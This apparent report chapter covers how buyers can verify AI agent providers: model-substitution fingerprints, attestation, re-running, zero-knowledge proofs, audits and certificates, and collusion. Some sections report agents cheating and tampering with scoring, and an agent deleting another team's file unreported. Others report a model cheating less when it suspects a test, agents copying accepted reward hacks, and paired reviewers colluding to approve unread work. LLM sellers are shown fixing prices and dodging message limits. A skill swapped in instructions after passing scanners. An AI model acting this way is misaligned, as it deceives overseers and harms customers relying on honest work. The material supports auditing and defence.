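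In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer AI models in regions the models' makers do not serve. They tested eight models at each of three resellers, using a fingerprint based on the answers to chosen questions. In 11 of the 24 cases, the fingerprint matched a model other than the one requested. For example, two resellers answered GPT-5 requests with text that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model from the same company, which would not have saved the reseller money.

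When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. If a tenth of all services cheat, about 22% of those it flags will be honest. They therefore treat a mismatch as evidence of substitution, not as proof.

A matching fingerprint does not prove good service either. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google and about 37% through the resellers, yet its fingerprint matched at all three.

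Some swaps are hard to notice in ordinary use. At one reseller, the model sold as GPT-4o-mini had a fingerprint that matched Qwen2.5-7B. The two models scored 44.6% and 42.9% on graduate-level science questions, but 14.4% and 3.3% on competition mathematics. A coding agent that made a similar swap might handle routine repairs well and fail on difficult ones. But neither study tested agents, and unofficial resellers may be worse than the average provider.

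### Testing the answers

Asking a model for its name doesn't prove which model is running, because the provider can instruct it to give any name. Cai, Shi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's writing from that of its quantized copy, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Better tests compare many answers with what the advertised model would probably have written.

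In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) run their own copy of the advertised model and use it to calculate how unlikely each of the provider's answers is. Honest providers use different randomness settings, which shift the results for all answers together, so the test first adjusts for that shift. It then counts the answers that are still very unlikely. An audit takes 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16 in total, and a few minutes on a graphics processor.

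When a substitute wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits at each of 26 services that appeared honest. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When one version of that release wrote a quarter of the answers, the test detected it 78% of the time if the answers were short but only 7% of the time if they were long.

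The test also flagged a service that openly adds its own instructions, doing so in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Coding agents normally add instructions too, so an auditor who did not know those instructions could mistake an honest agent for a dishonest one.

This method requires a copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which companies such as OpenAI do not release for their leading models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test that does not need the weights. An auditor asks the service for random digits and strings, then compares its answers with those from a trusted source. This can reveal a substitution because each model has its own biases when asked for random output. For pairs of models that were distinct enough to test, when a service substituted another model on 30% of requests, the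 test detected it 85% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%.

The same method found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same model, because they used different levels of precision or different low-level software. So a detected difference can mean that a provider runs the right model in an unusual way. A dishonest provider can also train a weak model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, or recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

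Output tests are more useful for choosing a supplier than for punishing one. If failing a test with a 3% false-alarm rate cost the repairer its $3,940 stake and $60 of reputation, each test would cost an honest repairer $120 on average, more than its $50 profit on the job.

### Remote attestation

A provider can offer stronger evidence by running its program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that is designed to keep out even the machine's owner. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines in this way. The buyer then checks the program from a distance:

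1. The processor loads the program and computes a hash of it, called a measurement.
2. The buyer's agent sends a random number, so that the provider cannot answer with an old report.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the number. Certificates link the signing key to the processor's manufacturer.
4. The buyer's agent verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value, which it gets from someone who has inspected the program.
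5. If they match, the agent encrypts its data so that only the protected program can read it.

Large language models run mainly on graphics processors, so the check has to cover those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how an Nvidia graphics processor starts in a protected mode and issues its own signed report. The buyer checks this report and the central processor's, and the graphics processor releases its encryption keys only if the whole chain is valid.

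Coverage depends on the chip. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 encrypts data travelling to and from the central processor but not data in its own memory. The later Blackwell generation encrypts both, along with the links between graphics processors. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips fall outside this scheme.

*EnclaveX* (2026) found that attesting an Intel TDX machine with an Nvidia H200 took about 1.16 seconds. A buyer can do this once per session, so the delay hardly matters for a repair and can be spread over thousands of lookups. After attestation, most of the overhead comes from encrypting data that moves between the CPU and GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study in which protected machines handled fewer requests and took longer to switch between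 models.

### When the hardware fails

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, a physical attack on the protected environments of current Intel and AMD server processors. SecurityWeek reported that it also broke Nvidia's graphics processor attestation, which relies on the central processor. Two earlier attacks had worked only on machines with an older type of memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, and said the software defences the researchers recommended were likely to be expensive.

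Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its products' protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for the same reason.

That position makes some sense for customers of a large cloud company, which guards its buildings and has a reputation to lose. In an open market, however, the provider may own the machine, and the buyer wants protection from the provider. An attestation also does not show where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden had found that an attacker could divert a connection from a genuine protected server to a compromised one without the client noticing. The weakness affected real systems,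 including one that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

Two more attacks followed in September 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a small, cheap device to interfere with protected machines on Intel and AMD processors, and could forge attestation reports for Intel's TDX. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that can also forge reports. It needs only software, so the exclusion of physical attacks from a product's guarantees does not apply to it.

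An operator that can forge reports can run any program and still pass the buyer's check. A provider that rents its machine from a cloud company normally controls neither the building nor the software that manages the server, so these attacks would be much harder for it. A cautious buyer could therefore ask the cloud company to confirm that it owns the attested machine.

### Re-running a sample

Re-running the work avoids relying on the provider's chips, but language models rarely produce exactly the same output twice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same question 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and gave 80 different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the result slightly, which can lead the model to choose a different word.

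Karvonen and colleagues designed a check that allows for these differences. The provider and the checker agree on a seed, a number that fixes all the random choices. The checker then feeds the provider's input and output into a trusted copy of the model and compares each output token (the word fragment a model writes in one step) with the one the copy would have chosen. When the provider is honest, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. The method almost perfectly detected models heavily quantized to four bits per weight within 300 tokens, but it needed thousands of tokens to detect subtler changes.

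Checking also takes less computing time than doing the work, because the copy can process the finished text all at once, three to five times as fast as a model writes it. Checking 5% of the output would therefore add between 1% and 1.7% to the computing time.

Suppose the coding agent uses a cheaper model than advertised for half of its steps, and each step is long enough for a check to reveal the swap. Checking five random steps would catch it 97% of the time. If the agent uses the cheaper model for only a tenth of its steps, 20 checks would catch it 88% of the time. The provider has to post a hash of its full log before the checker chooses the steps. Otherwise, the provider could redo the chosen steps with the advertised model.

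*EigenAI* (2026) instead makes the model give identical results every time and re-runs the work only if someone challenges it. Undisputed jobs cost little more than ordinary use, but someone needs a reason to challenge a result, as with UMA's claims.

The checker needs the weights, the complete input and the seed. A company that hires an agent built on an open model could get all three, and it already owns the code that the agent read. It could not get all three for a closed model.

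### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it used a particular set of weights without revealing them. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to those weights. It then produces a proof that its output follows from the buyer's input and the committed weights. Anyone can verify the proof without trusting a chip manufacturer.

Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model. In tests for *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove one run of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Verifying the proof took 2.4 seconds. The paper's own method takes milliseconds because it checks only part of the computation, but its security depends on an assumption about how models' internal values differ.

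Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) proved runs of a 32-billion-parameter model 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it used a faster graphics processor. Its proofs do not yet hide the model's weights, but FlashProve's do. *FlashProve-Next* calls FlashProve the most efficient system of its kind, but proving with FlashProve still takes about 71 to 93 times as long per graphics processor as an ordinary server takes to read the same text. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) proved 57 tokens a minute without a graphics processor, using a model of only 0.27 billion parameters.

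*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) scaled to a 70-billion-parameter model in a single run by proving a random sample of its layers. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

At Sable's speed, proving a million tokens from the 32-billion-parameter model would take between four and seven hours. If a suitable graphics processor rents for $3 an hour, the proof would cost $13 to $20, or up to 10% of the $200 fee for the coding job. The true cost would probably be higher, because a coding agent reads long files and the work per token grows with the length of the text. The leading coding models are also likely to be much larger. Even so, proof could now be affordable for a $200 job that a mid-sized open model can do.

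A valid proof may still be weak evidence of quality. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that a proof with hidden weights shows only that some set of weights produced the output. A provider could commit to a cheap model's weights, so the buyer needs a trusted party to confirm that the commitment belongs to the advertised model. These proofs also usually cover a version of the model that uses whole numbers, and its answers may differ slightly from the original's.

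| Method | What the checker needs | Reported cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output test | Hundreds of answers, plus a trusted copy or source of the model | Under $0.16 for 200 requests | Can miss close relatives and flag honest providers |
| Attestation | Protected hardware and the expected measurement | About 1.2 seconds per check, then some loss of speed | Attacks on the hardware can forge reports |
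| Re-running a sample | Weights, inputs and seed | 1% to 1.7% extra computing for a 5% sample | Does not work for closed models |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the right weights | Dozens of times the ordinary computing | Too slow for most large models |

### What the buyer still doesn't know

A developer objected on Ethereum's forum that ERC-8004 ignores an agent's model. Someone suggested in reply using re-running or attestation for services that depend on a particular model, and reputation for the rest. But a coding agent also includes a program that gives the model its instructions and tools, and the agent receives data from outside.

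| What the company wants to know | What an attestation can tell it |
|---|---|
| Did the advertised model do the repair? | Yes, if the measurement covers the model |
| Is the agent good at repairing payment pages? | Nothing |
| Were the agent's instructions harmless? | Which instructions it had, if the measurement covers them, but not whether they were safe |
| Were its outside data true? | Nothing beyond which program handled them |
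| Can the operator read the company's code? | No, if the program does not pass the code on and the hardware is sound |

The measurement covers only what the processor loads at the start. If the program then downloads its instructions from the operator's website, the operator can change them without changing the measurement, unless the program checks them against a fixed hash.

An agent that uses a closed model cannot include that model in the measurement. But its program can connect directly to the model company's servers and verify their web certificate, so a gateway cannot swap in a different model. The buyer still has to trust the model company to run the version it names.

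For the $200 repair, attestation would be most useful if the provider published its program and an auditor had inspected it. The company's agent could check the measurement before sending any files. If all the skimping came from using a cheaper model, and this check raised the chance of proving the swap from 50% to 100%, the stake needed to deter $110 of skimping would fall from $160 to $50.

Attestation also partly protects against the $2,000 loss, because the operator can no longer simply read passwords out of the company's files. But a prompt injection could still make the attested program send the passwords to a stranger, and an operator that can forge reports could steal them as easily as before. The company should therefore prefer a program that can contact only the model's maker and the company's own test server. Attestation would then show both which software the agent runs and that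 its contacts are restricted. The company still has little reason to accept less than the $3,940 stake unless it can also confirm that the machine belongs to a reputable cloud provider.

Which software supplied the exchange rate hardly matters, because an attested program will still pass on a false rate if its source is wrong. The buyer learns more by spending three cents to compare rates from three independent sellers.

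## Commissioning audits and reading certificates

Confirming which program did a repair doesn't help a buyer who doesn't know whether the program is any good. Somebody has to test the agent or inspect its work, but few buyers of a $200 repair will pay to investigate a provider they may use only once. An auditor can investigate once for many buyers and publish the result as a certificate. The certificate's value depends on what the auditor tested, which version, who paid, who chose the auditor, and what happens when an agent fails.

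### Why bad sellers want seals

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found that sites with the seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. It compared more than 500,000 popular sites using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Edelman's early account of the results, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, reported that 5.4% of TRUSTe's sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest. The gap remained after allowing for a site's popularity and type. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

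TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every site it certified had to change something first. The seal could still be misleading even if both claims were true. TRUSTe was checking privacy standards, which a site can meet while offering harmful downloads. The 12% failure rate is also hard to interpret without knowing who applied, since a dubious site may gain much more from a seal than one that already has a good name.

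In an invented example of how strong this effect can be, 40 of 1,000 coding agents are bad, and a test passes 95% of careful agents and 30% of bad ones. If all of them apply, about 1.3% of certified agents are bad. But if 80% of the bad agents and 20% of the careful ones apply, the test passes about 10 bad agents and 182 careful ones, so 5% of certified agents are bad, compared with 3.8% of uncertified agents. The $200 repair stops being worth buying when the share of bad agents reaches about 4.3%, so a buyer should hire only uncertified agents, even though most bad agents fail the test.

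A marketplace can avoid this by testing every agent that wants a certain kind of work, so that applying reveals nothing. Stricter checks help too. Edelman found that a rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat tougher requirements and a better record.

### Who picks the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years. The trial involved 473 plants, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes. Of these, 233 entered the new system and the rest carried on as before.

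Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Auditors under the old system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because a bad report had become likely and the regulator could act on it.

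The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so it can't separate their effects. It shows that auditors doing the same measurements can produce nearly useless reports or fairly honest ones, depending on who hires them. An agent marketplace could copy most of the design by charging a small levy on each job, choosing auditors at random and paying them from the pooled levies.

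### How many jobs to inspect

A marketplace doesn't have to inspect every repair, because a large enough penalty makes up for a low chance of being caught, as with a stake. The coding agent saves $110 by skimping, so if the marketplace inspects one job in ten, the penalty must be at least $1,100, leaving reputation aside. If an inspection reveals skimping only half the time, the penalty must be at least $2,200.

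Inspecting less often saves money on auditors but requires a larger penalty, which the provider must deposit in advance. The table's assumptions are that an inspection costs $50 and always finds the skimping, and that the provider deposits the full penalty for 30 days at a capital cost of 10% a year.

| Jobs inspected | Penalty needed | Inspection cost per job | Cost of the deposit per job | Total |
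|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $5,500 | $1.00 | $45.21 | $46.21 |
| 1 in 10 | $1,100 | $5.00 | $9.04 | $14.04 |
| 1 in 5 | $550 | $10.00 | $4.52 | $14.52 |
| All | $110 | $50.00 | $0.90 | $50.90 |

The cheapest rate is about one job in seven, but anything between one in ten and one in five costs nearly the same.

These figures hold only if the provider can't tell which jobs the auditor will inspect. It is safest for the provider to post a hash of the finished repair before the market draws the lottery. An auditor who instead poses as a customer and plants a test job may reveal the test, for example by paying from a new account or describing an unusually tidy bug.

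Auditors can also skimp, since one who approves the repair without reading it keeps nearly all of the $50 fee. To catch this, a second auditor can repeat a sample of the inspections, as the agencies in Gujarat did. If one inspection in ten is repeated, the penalty for skimping must be about $500 to deter it. An auditor who takes bribes from the provider has more to gain, so deterring bribery would require a larger penalty.

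To check the exchange rate, a monitoring firm can buy a lookup like any other customer and spend another two cents to compare it with rates from two other sellers. A seller who makes up a rate gains at most a cent per lookup, so if the firm checks one lookup in 100, a $1 penalty is enough to cancel the gain.

### Agent certificates in 2026

The best-known certificate for agents is AIUC-1, the standard behind the ElevenLabs insurance policy. It has 51 requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing from a firm that sells help with certification. As described by Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation for the standard, the audit goes much further than reading a company's policies. It includes a review of the agent's production code, configuration and logs, followed by thousands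 of adversarial prompts designed to make it misbehave.

| Buyer's question | Under AIUC-1 | What to find out before hiring |
|---|---|---|
| What did anyone test? | Code, settings, logs and the agent's responses to attacks | Whether the certificate covers this agent, with these tools and data, since the vendor sets the scope |
| Which version? | Technical tests at least quarterly, controls once a year | What has changed since the last test |
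| Who paid? | The vendor | Whether the auditor also sells the vendor advice |
| Who chose the auditor? | The vendor, from firms that AIUC accredits | Whether anyone outside AIUC checks the auditors |
| What happens after a failure? | The auditor helps the vendor find and close gaps | How many attempts came before the pass |

The vendor hires the auditor, as in Gujarat before the reform, and auditors compete for the vendor's business. AIUC does the technical testing itself, which leaves less room for a lenient auditor. Insurance may also help, because an insurer that relies on a worthless certificate pays the claims, whereas TRUSTe lost nothing directly when a certified site cheated someone. The strength of that pressure depends on how many certified agents carry insurance and who bears the losses.

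Although quarterly testing is frequent for an audit, a provider that changes its model at a random time will sell the untested version for about 45 days, on average, before the next test. A certificate that included the hash of the tested program would let buyers notice the change if attestation could confirm which version was running.

Other evaluators avoid payment from the companies they judge, or disclose it. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* follows AEF-1, a standard that requires evaluators to publish conflict-of-interest rules. The non-profit had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy, but 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. Publishing these figures lets buyers decide whether they matter. But evaluators like Transluce study major AI systems, and are unlikely to audit a one-person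 repair service, which is also unlikely to be able to afford a thorough audit.

### Add-ons that pass inspection

An agent can also change by installing a skill, an add-on made of written instructions and often a script that the agent runs. A coding agent with a bad skill may give a customer's passwords to a stranger even if its operator and model are sound. Skills have their own marketplaces, such as ClawHub, which serves the open-source agent OpenClaw. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) reported harmful skills there, including two programs that steal data from Macs. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) covered another trick on the site, in which a publisher claims a name that users would associate with someone else.

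Marketplaces mostly rely on automated scanners. To show their limits, a security firm called AIR built a harmless skill that passed scanners from Cisco and Nvidia and, by AIR's own count, reached 26,000 agents, according to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026). *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the method. The skill directed agents to fetch further instructions from a web address, and AIR changed the content at that address after the skill had passed, so no scanner could have found the new instructions in advance.

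Criminals have exploited the same gap between review and use. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal login details. One family of these copies reached 1.7 million downloads, so a high download count is not evidence that a skill is safe either.

Audits can also miss malware that was present from the start. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes lookalikes of popular coding skills that contained malware when first published. Each included a genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, and that updater loaded a malicious file placed beside it. One lookalike was still on the marketplace skills.sh with three independent security audits marked "PASS". Scanners that look for the same signs can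 all be fooled by the same disguise, so three passes may be no stronger evidence of safety than one.

These cases probably make scanners look worse than they are, because AIR, which found both the scanner gap and the Notepad++ campaign, sells security products, and because blocked skills rarely make the news. Scanners can still remove known malware and openly harmful instructions with little effort. To close the gap that AIR exploited, a marketplace would have to approve a fixed copy of the skill, including everything it downloads, and reject skills that take new instructions from the web.

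Small firms may not even get a malware scan. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), Anthropic checks add-ons for malicious code only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats, and tells smaller customers to read the code themselves.

### How often models cheat in tests

An agent may also take shortcuts when no attacker is involved. The most detailed public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests gives agents ordinary tasks and counts the runs in which they cheat, for instance by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was using and did not report it.

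The score is the average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for these public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
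|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A buyer can safely conclude that a coding agent built on one of the last two models needs more supervision than one built on the first two. Smaller differences are less reliable because 25 scenarios run five times each give only about 125 runs, so Astra's 0.8% is roughly one run. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 extends from 1.2% to 7.8%. If every cheat ruined a repair and caused the full $2,000 of damage, the most a buyer should pay would be $272 at 1.2% and $121 at 7.8%. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point would take about 1,500 runs.

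The ranking also depends on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's test, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a benchmark in which Fable cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus in about 30%. All these figures are for models alone, and the operator of a coding agent adds instructions and tools that can make the same model more or less careful.

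Cheating can also spoil a test of skill. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. NIST, the US standards body, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in real use. A coding agent could pass an exam on repairing payment pages by finding the published fix, then fail on a customer's page that has no published fix. Auditors therefore need to check how the agent reached its answer as well as the answer itself.

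### Agents that suspect a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner in the laboratory than on the road because engineers had programmed them to recognise the test. A language model may recognise a test even if nobody planned for it to. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) notes that models often state that they are in a test and speculate about its purpose.

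A model that suspects it is being tested may or may not behave differently. peralice checked this by adding one line to the prompt of a task on which Fable 5.2 often cheated. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds, a certificate based on an obvious test could list a 7% cheating rate for a model that cheats 34% of the time when customers use it.

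Hsu and Arnesen, who work at OpenAI, found a gap in the other direction. They compared how agents reacted to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, with correct and false descriptions shifting the results substantially in opposite directions. So an agent that wrongly guesses what the auditor wants may look worse than it is.

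The error can go either way, so a buyer can't correct for it by marking every score down. It's better for an auditor to inspect finished jobs that the agent did for real customers, and to pick those jobs after delivery, because then there is no test for the agent to notice. Where the job is too dangerous for that, the auditor can run tests that closely copy past jobs and compare the results with those of real ones.

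Many models write out their reasoning as they work, but reading it is becoming a less dependable way to check an agent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Agents can also behave differently when they work with others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with no shared work to copy, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An auditor who tests a coding agent alone could therefore pass one that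 cheats when it shares work with others. An agent that hires subcontractors will see their repairs, though rival providers may never see each other's.

### After a failure

If a provider can retake a test in private, a certificate mostly shows that the provider kept trying. A bad agent that passes 30% of the time has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. If the provider changes auditors between attempts, even the auditors won't know about the earlier failures. A marketplace can prevent this by recording each test before it starts and publishing every result, so that buyers can see the agent passed only once in five attempts. The provider could still leave its record behind by opening a new identity, unless the certifier checks who the operator is.

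An agent that fails a test should lose its certificate immediately. If tests are quarterly, an agent that fails in January and keeps its certificate until April could take dozens of $200 jobs. Before each job, the buyer's agent should check the certificate's current status with the issuer rather than rely on a copy in the provider's AgentCard.

A marketplace that posts a rejected repair in full as a warning could spread the shortcut to agents that read it. Most of Vaid's agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. The marketplace would do better to publish only the fact that the repair failed and show the code just to the provider and the auditor.

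## Finding agents that secretly act together

An auditor is no protection if it has a private deal with the provider, and such deals are hard to recognise in a market's records. Suppose the same five reviewers give top ratings to the same three coding agents within a few days. One operator may run all eight accounts, or several operators may have secretly agreed to praise one another. The reviewers may also belong to unrelated operators and judge alike because they run on the same language model. Tomašev and colleagues point out that digital agents may even be copies of a single model.

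The right response depends on why the accounts behave alike. If one operator runs them all, the market should count them as one. If separate operators have agreed to cheat, they should lose their deposits. Unrelated operators who use the same model have done nothing wrong, but five reviews from their agents may contain little more information than one. Identity checks help only against the single operator, because two verified companies can still make a secret agreement.

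### How a ring cheats

Two repairers can hire each other for $200 jobs, do no work and post top ratings. A group of three can pay in a circle so that nobody visibly returns a favour. Some of the closed payment loops that Ling and colleagues found on Base may be of this kind.

A buyer using the beta formula with a uniform prior wants to see 22 good jobs before paying $200, so three repairers who each need that record must fake 66 sales in total. They can pass the same $200 around for less than a dollar in fees on Base. If the marketplace takes 5% of every sale, the scheme costs $660, or $220 each, still far less than the $2,000 one of them could steal from a single customer.

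A ring can also attack a rival. Its members split the cost of one genuine $200 repair from the rival, then falsely report that the work failed. They have real proof of payment to support the complaint, and they still benefit from the repair. If the rival had a perfect record of 22 jobs, its beta score falls from 0.958 to 0.920, and it needs 22 more good jobs to get back above the buyer's threshold.

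Evaluators and auditors can collude too. An evaluator who approves skimped repairs might take half of the $110 the provider saves on each one. If the provider pays this share outside the market, the ledger shows only an ordinary approval and fee.

### What happens when AI agents check each other

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of language-model agents that checked each other's analysis of code. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after reading the complete log. Logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but the channel between the agents carried only 200 characters at a time, so no agent could approve anything without breaking the rule. The agents earned points for correct verdicts, and the correct verdict was usually to approve. In many pairs, the agents started to approve each other's work based on summaries. They could talk openly, but this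 began with an explicit agreement in only nine of the 45 pairs.

Cahyono then tried three ways to stop them. When the agents learned that the reward had ended, both still approved in 56% to 100% of rounds, depending on the model. Fining them for each unread log and naming the violation cut the rate from 83% to 19% for one model, but only from 100% to 82% and 86% for the other two. When Cahyono kept the reward and replaced one agent with one that used a different model, mutual approval returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

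Erasing both agents' memories ended the behaviour, as did letting complete logs through, after which the agents approved only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. This suggests that they were adapting to an impossible rule more than plotting fraud. The study covers only one game, and only pairs that had already colluded. But a market could easily create the same conditions by requiring evaluators to read all of a repairer's code and then paying them only $1 or sending them only a summary. It should fix such conditions before looking for agents to blame.

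Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, also allowed open communication, this time between competing sellers. Five sellers offered metal that cost them $80 to five buyers who valued it at $100, so the competitive price was $90. Sellers who could message one another coordinated more and asked for more than $90. They did not clearly gain from this. Their total profit averaged $451 with messages and $613 without, with wide margins of error.

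Warning the sellers that a regulator was watching lowered the average price from $90.52 to $86.24. When the regulator limited messages to five characters, some sellers switched to arrows and emojis. Once the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission agents with poor profit margins, the warning had little effect and prices averaged $96.16. In an open market, each agent's operator writes its instructions, so a marketplace's warnings could fail in the same way.

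### Coordination without messages

Agents can keep prices high without communicating. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two sellers each saw the other's past prices and had instructions to maximise their own long-run profit. They settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars into an agent's plans, that agent charged more. The result also held with the newer GPT-5.2.

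Two studies examined whether differences between agents prevent collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two patient sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one seller cared only about immediate profit, and to 3% with five patient sellers. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one had little effect. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed the cheapest models of four companies in four-seller markets. Mixing did not reduce collusion by itself, although markets with one model from each company were less collusive than the average single-model market.

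These pricing experiments show that agents can coordinate by watching one another's public actions. They did not test ratings, but ratings are also public, and an agent that returns every good rating with another could start an exchange of favours without sending any messages. *Colosseum* (2026), which presents a framework for auditing collusion, argues that auditors need to analyse messages and actions together. An investigator with only the ledger can see payments and ratings but not the agents' messages.

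### Random panels and shared mistakes

Choosing evaluators at random makes a private deal with any one of them less useful. To control a panel of five, an attacker needs at least three seats. If it controls a fraction *q* of a large pool, the chance of this is

10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵.

An attacker with 20% of the pool controls a panel of five 5.8% of the time, and an attacker with 40% controls it 31.7% of the time. A panel of 11 lowers these figures to 1.2% and 24.7%, so a larger panel helps much less when the attacker has a large share. If a panel of five must confirm every proven theft, the stake that deters the $2,000 theft rises from $3,940 to about $4,190 at 20% and $5,800 at 40%. Joining the pool also has to be expensive, because an attacker with 200 of 1,000 accounts can reach 40% by adding 333 more.

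Mistakes by honest panellists make the attacker's task easier. If the attacker holds 20% of the pool and each honest panellist has an independent 10% chance of approving a bad repair, the panel approves it 13.8% of the time.

When five honest judges each err independently in 10% of cases, the majority is wrong in only 0.9% of cases. If they all err on the same cases, the majority is wrong in 10% of them, so five judges are no more accurate than one.

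Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a figure of 87% on a legal test. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on that test, below the best single model's 90.5%.

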